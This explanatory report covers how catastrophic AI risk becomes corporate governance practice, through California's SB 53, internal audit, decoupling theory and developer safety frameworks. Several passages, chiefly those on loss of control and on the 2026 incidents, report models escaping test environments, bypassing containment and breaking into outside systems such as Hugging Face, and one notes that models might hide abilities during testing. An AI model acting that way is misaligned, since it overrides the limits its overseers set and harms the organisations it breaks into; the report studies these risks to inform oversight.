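# How catastrophic AI risk is translated into corporate governance, and whether the result changes outcomes

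## Catastrophic AI risk and how companies manage risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that an AI system contributes to mass death, very large economic damage or a loss of human control. The idea began with researchers and the companies that build the most capable systems. It has since entered corporate governance, the arrangements through which shareholders, directors and managers run a company and check one another. Boards, committees and compliance staff at companies that have never trained an AI model now handle some version of the idea.

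Researchers warn that AI could harm humanity. In a bank or a retailer, that warning becomes an item on the agenda of a quarterly meeting, with a short paper and perhaps fifteen minutes for discussion. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, contains both the warning and a quarterly reporting duty. Its opening findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as dangers of advanced AI. A later section applies to the largest AI companies. When an employee who works on these risks reports a public danger through the company's anonymous channel, the company must share the report with its officers and directors "at least once each quarter". Both passages are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in an online archive of AI laws.

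Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Ordinary companies buy the models, use them or are affected by them.

### What counts as catastrophic

AI could cause a catastrophe in two main ways, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a model gives someone who wants to do harm the skills they lack, such as how to grow and spread a pathogen, make a nerve agent, or break into the computers that run a power grid. In loss of control, a model pursues an aim its makers did not want and evades the monitoring or shutdown that should stop it. This can happen without anyone intending harm.

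Loss of control is less conjectural than it was until recently. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to implement SB 53, describes models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. These break-ins were far short of a catastrophe, but they involved a step that conjectures about loss of control depended on, in which a model leaves the place where its makers put it.

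A statute needs a sharper line than "catastrophic", and SB 53 draws one with numbers. A catastrophic risk, for the purposes of the act, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two harms: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

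- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

So the definition has a test of scale and a test of conduct, and a risk must pass both. If a model escaped its test environment, copied itself to a rented server and did $5 million of damage, it would have evaded control, but the damage would be 200 times too small. The escape would count only if far greater harm was also foreseeable. Summaries easily lose the requirement to pass both tests. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a think tank, lists the scale of harm and the kinds of conduct as four alternatives joined by "or", so a model that merely evaded control would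 qualify. This small change widens the definition, so not every retelling weakens it.

The legal definition is broader than the original warning in one respect and narrower in others. Its threshold of fifty casualties is far below harm to humanity. A summer 2025 draft, which a California Assembly committee analysed, set the figure at 100. But the definition covers only a "single incident", which excludes harm that builds up through thousands of small frauds. The legislature also excluded harm from information publicly available in much the same form, harm from lawful activity of the federal government, and falls in share value, even after an accident.

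The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts the heaviest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of the models, by default every three months. Any developer of a frontier model must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue. An ordinary company has no duties under the act, though its staff, like any member of the public, may report an incident. It appears in the act's definition of catastrophic risk only as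 the "user" whose control a model might evade.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). SB 53 may still change. OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. The following month, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

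On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations that go much further. The state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing at every stage of a model's life and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Johnson (2026) explains in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the state could use this power when a developer refuses to contain a dangerous system. These proposals need legislation. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described in June, would instead override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 also has a clause that makes it yield to federal law wherever the two conflict.

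### Who does what in a large company

An ordinary company assigns a new danger to people in existing roles, most of which are older than AI, instead of creating a new structure to manage it.

Shareholders elect the board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the company's strategy and supervises how managers handle the main risks, a duty known as board oversight. Most directors of a large listed company work part-time and meet several times a year, so they depend heavily on information from managers. Boards do much of their detailed work in committees. The audit committee oversees the accounts and the auditors and, in many companies, cybersecurity and other technical risks. Some companies have a separate risk committee, and US rules require the largest banks to have one.

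The chief risk officer runs the company-wide process for finding and ranking risks. Nearly all banks and insurers have one, while a retailer or manufacturer may leave the job to its finance department. The chief information security officer protects computers and data and leads the response to security breaches. Many companies now also have an AI steering committee, in which managers from several departments set rules for AI and approve its uses.

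Two kinds of auditor check the work of others in a company, and outsiders often confuse them. Internal auditors, usually employees, test whether the company's processes work as managers believe they do. The external auditor is a separate accounting firm that gives an opinion on the financial statements and, at larger US listed companies, on the controls behind them. A clean opinion from the external auditor is no evidence that the company's AI systems are safe, because the audit does not examine their safety.

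The Three Lines Model is the usual way to describe these roles. It comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international body for internal auditors, which reissued it in July 2026 with boards as its main audience. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises who belongs in each line. The first line is the managers and staff who run an activity and therefore own its risks. The second line is the specialists who advise, monitor and challenge them, such as the risk, security, legal and compliance teams. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of both and reports to the board, so that a manager cannot easily hide a bad finding.

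The separation matters because people judge their own work leniently. A sales manager with a target to meet will tend to find the new chatbot safe enough, so someone without that target should assess it, and someone who did not help design the safeguards should assess them. The IIA accepts that the head of internal audit sometimes takes on second-line work as well, but asks for safeguards when that happens, since the auditor may otherwise end up reviewing their own work.

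Until 2020, the Three Lines Model was called the Three Lines of Defense. The IIA dropped "of Defense", according to Radical Compliance's *IIA Unveils New Three Lines Model*, after critics complained that the word "defense" made people think too much about reducing risk and too little about taking the right risks. The IIA's 2020 *Three Lines Model* accordingly describes structures that help an organisation achieve its objectives. Companies use the model to pursue their own aims with fewer unwelcome surprises. Harm to outsiders counts when it threatens those aims, through a lawsuit, a fine or lost customers, or when the board decides that it matters for its own sake.

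### Four tools, and one company that uses them

A hypothetical insurer pays a developer for access to a frontier model and uses it to answer customers' messages about their policies. The assistant can look up a customer's record and approve small refunds.

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the practice of managing all of a company's risks under one framework instead of department by department. The IIA lists five activities within ERM: identifying, assessing, managing, monitoring and reporting risks. For the insurer, ERM means that the assistant's risks go through the same process as storm claims and interest rates, so the chief risk officer can compare them. Without it, the customer service department would worry about wrong answers, the security team would worry about stolen data, and the company could miss that both risks depend on the same supplier.

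The risk register is the list that this process produces. Each risk has an owner, a score and planned controls. Many companies get the score by rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. The insurer's entries might read as follows, with figures made up for the purpose:

| Risk | Owner | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Planned control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant tells a customer that a claim is covered when it is not | Head of customer service | 4 | 2 | 8 | Staff check any message that promises a payment |
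| Outsider tricks the assistant into revealing other customers' records | Chief information security officer | 2 | 4 | 8 | Assistant can open only the record of the customer who has logged in |
| Developer withdraws the model at short notice | Head of IT | 2 | 3 | 6 | Contract with a second supplier; staff ready to take calls |

An internal control is a routine check that a company builds into its work to prevent or catch errors and abuse. One example is the rule that the assistant may refund up to $50 on its own but must pass anything larger to an employee. The payment system blocks larger refunds until the employee approves them, so the control does not depend on anyone remembering to be careful. Internal auditors can test it by attempting a $60 refund without approval.

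In the risk factors section of their annual reports, US listed companies must describe the material factors that make an investment in them risky. The insurer might tell investors that it relies on a few AI suppliers and that errors by the assistant could lead to claims, fines or a loss of reputation. These disclosures are meant for shareholders outside the company, who could lose money if its shares fall in value, a loss that SB 53 leaves out.

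The insurer's register doesn't mention pathogens or a model that evades its makers. There is a decent argument for leaving them out, since the insurer did not train the model it uses, cannot inspect it and has no laboratory. California legislators reasoned similarly when they applied SB 53 to frontier developers and wrote that they wished to avoid burdening smaller companies. The register still covers catastrophic risk indirectly. If California gained its shutdown power and used it, the insurer would experience that risk as a supplier problem, which is the third row of its table and has a score of 6.

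### The path from the warning to the agenda

The idea of catastrophic AI risk reaches insurers in stages, starting with developers and governments. Developers write frameworks that set out which capabilities would be dangerous and what they will do about them. Governments decide how much of this to require, and that is in dispute. While Newsom was considering his AI bills in September 2026, executives of the leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

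The next group is the intermediaries, which include supervisors, standards bodies and advisers. Supervisors are the agencies that oversee banks, insurers and other regulated firms. Standards bodies write the management standards that companies can seek certification against. Advisers, such as law firms, accountants and consultants, tell companies how these developments affect them. For example, in its summary of California's two auditing laws, the law firm WilmerHale advised organisations that rely on AI to watch the laws closely, because outside audits may become a larger part of "AI compliance programs". Most of these organisations don't train frontier models, and the audits remain voluntary for the developers that do. Advisers also have services to sell. Mims's summary of the Three Lines Model, which an accounting firm published, ends with an invitation to hire the firm's internal audit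 team.

Companies come last, and there the idea becomes a committee, a policy, a row in a register or a paragraph in the annual report.

Any idea, including catastrophic AI risk, changes when people in a new setting adopt it for their own purposes, which scholars of organisations call translation. The change may be harmless or even an improvement, as when a vague fear becomes a testable rule about refunds. It becomes dilution when it removes the part that would have required different conduct. A company can also have the committee, the policy and the register and go on exactly as before, which the same scholars call decoupling. The insurer has a fairly concrete way to test whether its governance works. It can check whether the agenda item led it to refuse, delay or change any use of the assistant, and whether fewer customers came to harm as a result.

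## Why organisations adopt structures that may not change what they do

An insurer that sets up an AI committee and otherwise carries on as before still has to spend managers' time, write a policy and perhaps pay a consultant. Sociologists have studied why organisations adopt such structures since the 1970s. They usually answer that the structures win the approval of outsiders whose support the organisation needs, whether or not they improve any decision. Economists have tended to answer that companies keep such structures because they work.

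### Formal structure as ceremony

By the 1970s researchers had repeatedly found that organisations did not run the way their charts and rulebooks suggested. Employees broke rules, managers did not follow through on decisions, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why formal structure kept spreading anyway. The standard explanation was efficiency, since large, complex operations need the coordination that departments and procedures provide. Meyer and Rowan accepted this as a partial explanation and added another. People in a modern society share beliefs about what any responsible organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme, and courts, professions and public opinion enforce those beliefs. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs myths because people take them for granted without checking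 whether the structures work.

Their simplest example is No Smoking signs, which protect a building's owner against a charge of negligence, and against the state closing the building, "regardless of their enforcement". The signs may also stop people smoking, but the protection does not depend on that. Economic forecasts can have a similar use. Even if nobody in the company reads or believes them, managers whose plan has failed can use them to show investors that they followed a prudent procedure. An AI policy could protect the insurer in the same way after a bad incident.

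Decoupling follows from a conflict between general rules and particular work. A standard curriculum suits some classes badly, and a conventional treatment makes little sense for some patients. Staff who followed every rule would do worse work, but an organisation that openly dropped the rules would lose its legitimacy. So it keeps the rules officially and lets staff depart from them in practice. To protect this arrangement, managers delegate to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data that might embarrass them. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients", Meyer and Rowan wrote. A hospital can always show that it treated someone, but its cure rate might raise questions. Accreditors and trustees help by accepting credentials at face value.

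None of this requires anyone to lie. Staff assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs, and many work hard behind the scenes to make that assumption true, so Meyer and Rowan called the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent". They took no position on whether such organisations are less effective overall, and their article, a theoretical essay with illustrations, does not measure how often decoupling happens.

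Ceremony matters most where outsiders find results hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car and reject it, but they cannot so easily discredit a high school graduate. The insurer's refund errors are easy to judge because someone can count them. Its contribution to preventing an AI catastrophe is even harder to judge than a graduate, because a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether the committee is excellent or useless.

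### Why companies end up with the same structures

Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper because they draw on the same shared beliefs. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, first published in 1983 and later reprinted, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) explain in more detail how this happens. They argue that managers who try to change their organisations end up making them more alike, and they describe three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from governments, funders and others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty about what works, which leads managers to copy organisations that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members train in similar ways and carry the same ideas from job to job.

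The New York public television station WNET faced all three pressures, according to *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024), a Stanford business school article on the theory's origins. The Reagan administration had cut the government funding WNET relied on, so the station had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. It also faced the kind of uncertainty that leads organisations to copy their competitors, and professionals moved between employers. DiMaggio and Powell compared consulting firms to a travelling planter who spreads "a few organizational models throughout the land". WNET's consultants advised the station, which had many small, independent departments, to reorganise from the top down, and it came to look like any other broadcaster.

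A company that buys AI can face the same pressures within a single year. Its regulator may ask who is responsible for AI, a rival may announce a steering committee, and the company may hire a chief risk officer from a bank that already had one. These events don't show whether such a committee helps.

In a lecture at the University of Bergen, *The Iron Cage Revisited* (2023), Powell himself confined the theory to settings where competition does not weed out poor performers. Where competition is fierce, organisations also become similar, but because the unfit ones disappear. So a survey that finds AI committees at most large companies cannot show, from that number alone, whether companies copied a fashion or discovered something useful. Powell also conceded that the theory does not explain much about what happens when the pressures conflict, for example when lawyers and engineers want different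 things. Beckert's *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (2010) notes that DiMaggio and Powell never meant to claim that convergence matters more than divergence, though much of the later research emphasised convergence. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Boxenbaum and Jonsson's review of four decades of studies, lists how convergence and decoupling affect each other among the questions that still need examining.

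### Two kinds of decoupling

In a 2012 article, *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of gap. Policy–practice decoupling is a gap between an organisation's policy and what it does. The insurer would have this gap if its staff ignored the rule that an employee must approve any refund above $50. Means–ends decoupling is a gap between what an organisation does and the result. The insurer would have this gap if its staff followed every rule and completed a risk form for each new use of AI, but none of the form's questions would reveal a dangerous use.

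They argued that the gap between means and ends has become the more common and more consequential of the two, because demands for transparency make it harder for organisations to ignore their own policies. It tends to arise where causes are hard to trace or results are hard to measure. Organisations then build increasingly complex internal structures to monitor the work, reform themselves continually and often divert resources from their main purpose. This process can reinforce itself, because an organisation that can't tell whether its risk form works may respond to a disappointing year by adding a second form.

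In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) found both gaps among charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. They interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits about strategic planning, a business practice that funders had begun to demand. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing one, and 80 leaders discussed theirs in enough detail to classify. In 24 cases the plan went unused; some leaders called theirs a "doorstop" or could not find it. In 49 cases planning had become routine, but the leaders could not say for certain whether it helped their charity achieve its mission.

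The researchers called this second outcome symbolic implementation. The label is a little harsh, since planning may have helped some of the 49 in ways that nobody could prove. The evidence is also limited to what leaders said in interviews, and two researchers who classified the outcomes separately agreed 74 per cent of the time. The differences between the groups are still informative. People other than the director and the board, such as staff or clients, took part in planning at 90 per cent of the charities that made it routine and 67 per cent of those that shelved it. Only one of the 24 shelved plans had come from a leader who wanted a management tool.

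An organisation can adopt a structure in good faith and then fail to carry it out. The leader of an infertility support group had planned in earnest, then found that she could not afford the staff her plan required. "They were just fantasies", she said of the decisions. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordination across the firm, some gaps were intentional and others were not. An outsider therefore cannot infer a company's motives from an idle AI committee alone.

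### How ideas and rules change as they travel

In the discussion so far, the structure has stayed the same while practice varied. Scandinavian researchers, among them Barbara Czarniawska and Kerstin Sahlin, pointed out that the idea itself also changes as it spreads, because each person who writes or reads an account of a practice edits it. Sahlin identified regular patterns in this editing. Writers drop the details of time and place that made a practice succeed, so that it seems to suit everyone. They simplify a messy history into a cause followed by an effect, and they give the practice a memorable label. For example, "A bank with 40 model specialists caught a faulty credit model" can become "AI committees reduce risk", and a retailer with no specialists can then adopt the committee.

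Editing can also make an idea more demanding. The director of one soup kitchen studied by Bromley and colleagues used strategic planning to ask, "Is there still a need for us to be here?" Few businesses would use strategic planning, a tool for growth, to question whether they should exist. Only a comparison of the versions can therefore show whether a change of wording has diluted an idea.

Laws change in this way too, and companies can help define the standards by which courts judge them. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, traced this process in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade discrimination at work but said little about how employers should comply. Employers responded with written policies, equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another as what the law required, and in time judges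 began to treat the measures as evidence of fair treatment. In 1998 the Supreme Court let employers defend some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available.

Such an office may change little. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) summarises one of Edelman's cases, in which the affirmative action officer at a small liberal arts college issued policy statements that met the legal requirements while preserving discretion over hiring and promotion. Industries sometimes write the standard themselves instead of leaving it to the courts, as chemical manufacturers did after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. SB 53 is in between, because the state requires a framework for catastrophic risk and the developer writes it.

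Edelman's argument can be read optimistically, since a vague law needs somebody to work out the details and employers know their own workplaces. The danger comes when judges or regulators stop asking whether the procedures work, and governments may not always want to ask. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) questions the usual assumption that policymakers who promote a practice sincerely expect it to work. If a government mainly wants to be seen to act, an idle committee suits both the government and the organisation, so neither has a reason to look closely.

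### Audits and plans for the unmanageable

Regulators and boards that do want to check usually send an auditor. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that this can move attention away from the risk itself. An auditor cannot watch everything a company does, so the auditor examines the company's own checks and the records they leave. Managers learn which records satisfy the auditor and produce more of them, and work that leaves a clear record gains importance at the expense of hard judgements that leave none. At the insurer, an auditor could confirm in an afternoon that every use of AI has a completed risk form, but finding out whether the answers were right would take someone who understands the model several weeks.

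Bromley and colleagues report that Power treated new audit committees and audit officers as a first sign of decoupling, because such units can absorb the auditors' demands and leave the rest of the organisation undisturbed. This conflicts with the Three Lines Model, which recommends an independent audit function so that managers cannot hide bad findings. Both can be right about different companies, depending on whether the unit's findings reach someone who acts on them.

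The problem is worse when nobody has managed the risk before. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters such as a nuclear war, an accident at a nuclear power station and a giant oil spill. Unlike a fire brigade, which can draw on thousands of past fires, the planners had no comparable experience, so they relied on events that seemed similar: officials planned for nuclear war based on floods and hurricanes, and oil companies planned for enormous spills based on small ones. Clarke called the results fantasy documents. They reassured the public that the danger was under control, which helped the risky activity go ahead. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the companies had a plan for a very large spill, but crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

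Such plans may still be worth writing, because the work introduces people who will need one another in an emergency and may show them how little they know. The harm comes when an organisation presents a guess as a capability. AI planners have little experience to draw on, but they can now study one real escape, in which models broke out of OpenAI's test and into Hugging Face's systems. They have nothing comparable for a model that causes mass casualties.

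### The case that boards monitor because it pays

Economists explain boards as a way for owners to supervise managers. Shareholders hire managers whose interests differ from theirs, and a manager may prefer a bigger company, a larger office or a quiet life to a higher return. In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling called the resulting losses agency costs. Shareholders elect a board because supervision costs less than the losses it prevents. On this view, a committee exists because it is worth having, and a company that kept expensive committees that did nothing would lose out to rivals.

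Share buybacks offer a test of whether companies carry out the plans they adopt. In a buyback, a company purchases its own shares, which returns spare cash to investors before managers can spend it on acquisitions or perks. Board approval authorises the purchases but does not oblige the company to make them. Westphal and Zajac followed 412 large and medium-sized US companies, which adopted 544 of these plans between September 1986 and December 1990, and compared the shares each company bought with the number it had authorised. On average, companies bought about 9 per cent of the available shares in a year. They bought less where the chief executive had more power over the board, measured by such things as whether the chief executive also chaired it and how many directors had joined during his or her tenure. Companies also bought less if their directors sat on the boards of others that had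 not carried out their plans, so executives may learn from one another how to adopt a plan without acting on it.

The result partly supports both theories. Agency theory predicts that a board with real independence will make managers keep their promises, and such boards did get more of the buyback carried out. But the effect was small. By the study's estimates, a company whose chief executive had clearly above-average power bought back roughly 0.4 percentage points less of the available shares each year, compared with the average of 9 per cent. Westphal and Zajac corrected for differences between companies with and without buyback plans, but boards that can stand up to a chief executive may differ in other ways too. Agency theory has more difficulty explaining why share prices rose after companies adopted plans that they then did not carry out. In the same researchers' earlier work, 54 per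 cent of long-term incentive plans for executives never granted any shares, and investors welcomed those plans as well. If investors cannot tell which plans will be carried out, competition will not remove the ones that won't be.

Shareholders do not bear the whole loss from a catastrophe, because they can lose no more than they have invested. If a company worth $200 million contributed to $1 billion of damage, its owners would lose at most a fifth of that, and other people would bear the rest. Even a board that served its shareholders perfectly would therefore spend too little on prevention. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies has more reason to care, since the damage would reduce the value of its other holdings, but it rarely has much say over any one company's AI committee.

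### How ceremony can turn into practice

A structure adopted for show may later change what an organisation does. Companies that set up an office usually hire someone to run it, and that person often believes in the job. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes one such change at a government agency in a formerly communist country. The agency adopted a formal method for setting budgets, but its officials at first went on dividing the money as they saw fit. As new staff who believed in the method replaced them, the agency began using it to set budgets.

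Outsiders can also help by quoting a company's policy back to it. An employee who objects to a risky use of AI has a stronger position if the company has already promised in writing to review such uses. This is the best argument for welcoming even a hollow AI committee, and a reason not to judge one in its first year. But hollow committees don't always become effective. Members of a committee that has approved everything for five years have learned to expect approval, and Westphal and Zajac found that companies that had left executive incentive plans unused later carried out less of their planned buybacks.

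### Four signs of substantive adoption

Since a committee's existence settles nothing, a judgement has to rest on what happened after the company set it up. Four signs are visible to someone with access to minutes, budgets and incident records. For the insurer they would look like this:

| Sign | If adoption is substantive | If it is purely symbolic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A decision stopped or changed | The committee refused to let the assistant read medical records, or delayed a launch until staff had fixed a fault | The committee approved every proposal, some of them after launch |
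| Money moved | The company paid for testing and signed the contract with a second supplier | The policy promises testing and has no budget |
| Someone with the knowledge and power to object | A person who understands the model sees proposals early and can block them | Senior managers read a two-page summary, and the expert has no vote |
| A measured outcome that improved | Wrong promises of payment fell from 30 to 10 in every 10,000 messages | The annual report counts meetings, policies and completed training |

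Any of these signs can mislead on its own. A committee that never refuses anything may have deterred bad proposals, so it also matters whether teams change their plans before submitting them. A committee can also reject a trivial project for show. Spending is harder to fake, which is why Westphal and Zajac could learn so much from the shares companies actually bought, but paying a consultant to write another policy is weak evidence of change. A person with the formal power to object may know that using it would end their career, so the record of past objections matters more than the job description.

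The first three signs show that a company has closed the gap between policy and practice. Only the measured outcome can show whether the practice improves results, and it has to be compared with the outcome at insurers that have no committee. Wrong promises might have fallen because the developer released a better model, in which case they would have fallen at those insurers too. There is also a selection problem, since the companies that set up committees may already have been the careful ones.

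A company cannot count the catastrophes it has prevented, so for the most serious risks the last row has to use substitute measures. For example, the insurer could run a drill in which the assistant starts sending customers' records to an unknown address, time how long staff take to notice and shut it down, and repeat the drill six months later.

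## How AI developers turned catastrophic risk into controls and audits

Developers can't count the catastrophes they prevent, so they test whether a model has the abilities it would need to cause one. If tests show that a model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, the developer knows the danger has grown before anyone dies. Most leading developers have published safety frameworks, which describe what they will do when tests find such an ability. Anthropic's is called the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's is called the *Preparedness Framework*.

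### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first framework for managing catastrophic AI risk in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, other AI companies promised governments that they would do the same, and by the end of 2025 twelve developers had a framework.

A framework sets a threshold for each dangerous capability, a test for whether a model has reached it, and the safeguards required if it has. For biological and chemical weapons, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known threat, and "Critical" if it would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI tests its models against these thresholds before release. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before customers can use it, while a model at Critical also needs them during development,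 because someone could steal it or staff could misuse it before release.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) work at SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describes the ideal form of such a rule as a pair of measurements. A key risk indicator tracks how dangerous the model has become, and a key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching threshold. A developer that can't meet it should pause development or release.

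Suppose a developer asks 100 novices to plan a laboratory procedure, 50 with the model's help and 50 without. (The figures in this example are made up.) If the helped group gets at least 20 percentage points more of the steps right, the developer's filter must stop at least 999 of every 1,000 attempts by hired testers to extract dangerous instructions. At that rate, if people made 10,000 malicious attempts a year, about ten would get through. Whether ten is too many depends on how many would end in an attack and how many people an attack would kill, so the developer also has to state the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Real frameworks are weakest on this requirement. All twelve developers scored below 25 per cent on it in the SaferAI assessment, often because they relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

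Even a loosely worded rule can change what a developer does. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter protections than its earlier models had, including filters against requests for help with biological weapons and tighter security against theft. Anthropic's policy required these protections because tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although the company had not shown that the model was dangerous.

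Turning catastrophic risk into controls keeps the link to mass death and gives employees something they can test, but it works better for some dangers than others. Developers mostly work from a fixed list, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers not yet on it. For loss of control, Stelling and colleagues found that developers usually describe open research questions instead of safeguards. Part of the reason is scientific, since researchers have no agreed test for whether a model will evade control in a situation it has never encountered, and a capable model might hide its abilities during testing. Chemical weapons are easier to test for because chemists know what making a nerve agent takes, so a tester can check whether a model supplies it.

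### What twelve developers promised

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a developer finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each of the 780 judgements comes with quotations and reasons that others can check. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

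They also calculated that a developer would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied its peers' best practice on every criterion. The gap was widest for governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the combined best was 75, compared with 17 and 39 for risk analysis. This seems odd at first, because governance ought to be easier. A developer can already appoint a chief risk officer, but measuring whether a model might deceive its makers may need methods that don't exist yet.

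Few of the twelve frameworks mention a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and the median score for having one was zero. Only Anthropic described a similar post in detail, and three others, including Microsoft, mentioned something close to it. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Insurers and banks have had both for decades, so AI developers promise less on this point than many of their customers already do.

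The developers have a fair defence. The scores measure documents, so a company would score zero for a strong internal audit team that its framework doesn't mention, and well for a polished paragraph about a team it doesn't have. Scoring involves judgement, and the criteria follow SaferAI's own work, led by Siméon Campos, who was also one of the assessors. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Developers also have a reason to keep some freedom of action when they face capabilities that nobody has seen before.

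AI developers have kept a lot of discretion over how they apply their frameworks. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often don't specify who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Several developers measure risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one careless developer could lower the standard for others. Some commitments have also weakened between versions. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to make them safe, but it dropped the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026.

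California's SB 53 makes this vagueness matter more, because the state can fine a large developer for violating a framework that the developer wrote itself. A court could much more easily find that a developer had broken a promise to block 999 attempts in 1,000 than a promise to take "appropriate" measures. The law may therefore encourage vaguer frameworks, although a very vague one could fail to include everything the act requires. In 2025, the frameworks were better suited to helping developers improve their own methods than to letting outsiders hold them to account, a view Stelling and colleagues share.

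### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 it became public that AI developers' written safeguards did not always work. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which their models got out. OpenAI had a mechanism to keep its model off the web, but the model bypassed it and breached Hugging Face, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

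Better engineering might have prevented that bypass, but it would not have fixed a different failure, which *The New York Times* reported on September 29. According to the summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Organisations usually guard against this by giving the people who raise warnings a route to somebody the executives don't control.

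### The White House Accord, layer by layer

On the same day, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a document at the White House that offers such a route. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

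The better-known name is misleading. In the research literature, superintelligence means a system far more capable than the best human minds, which researchers fear humans could not control. But Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). In this document, therefore, the phrase simply means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, and it covers even the chatbots that federal agencies buy.

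The accord's text is more modest and about a page long. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report, reproduces most of it. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have "four layers of controls and audits", each of which closely resembles a practice in ordinary corporate governance.

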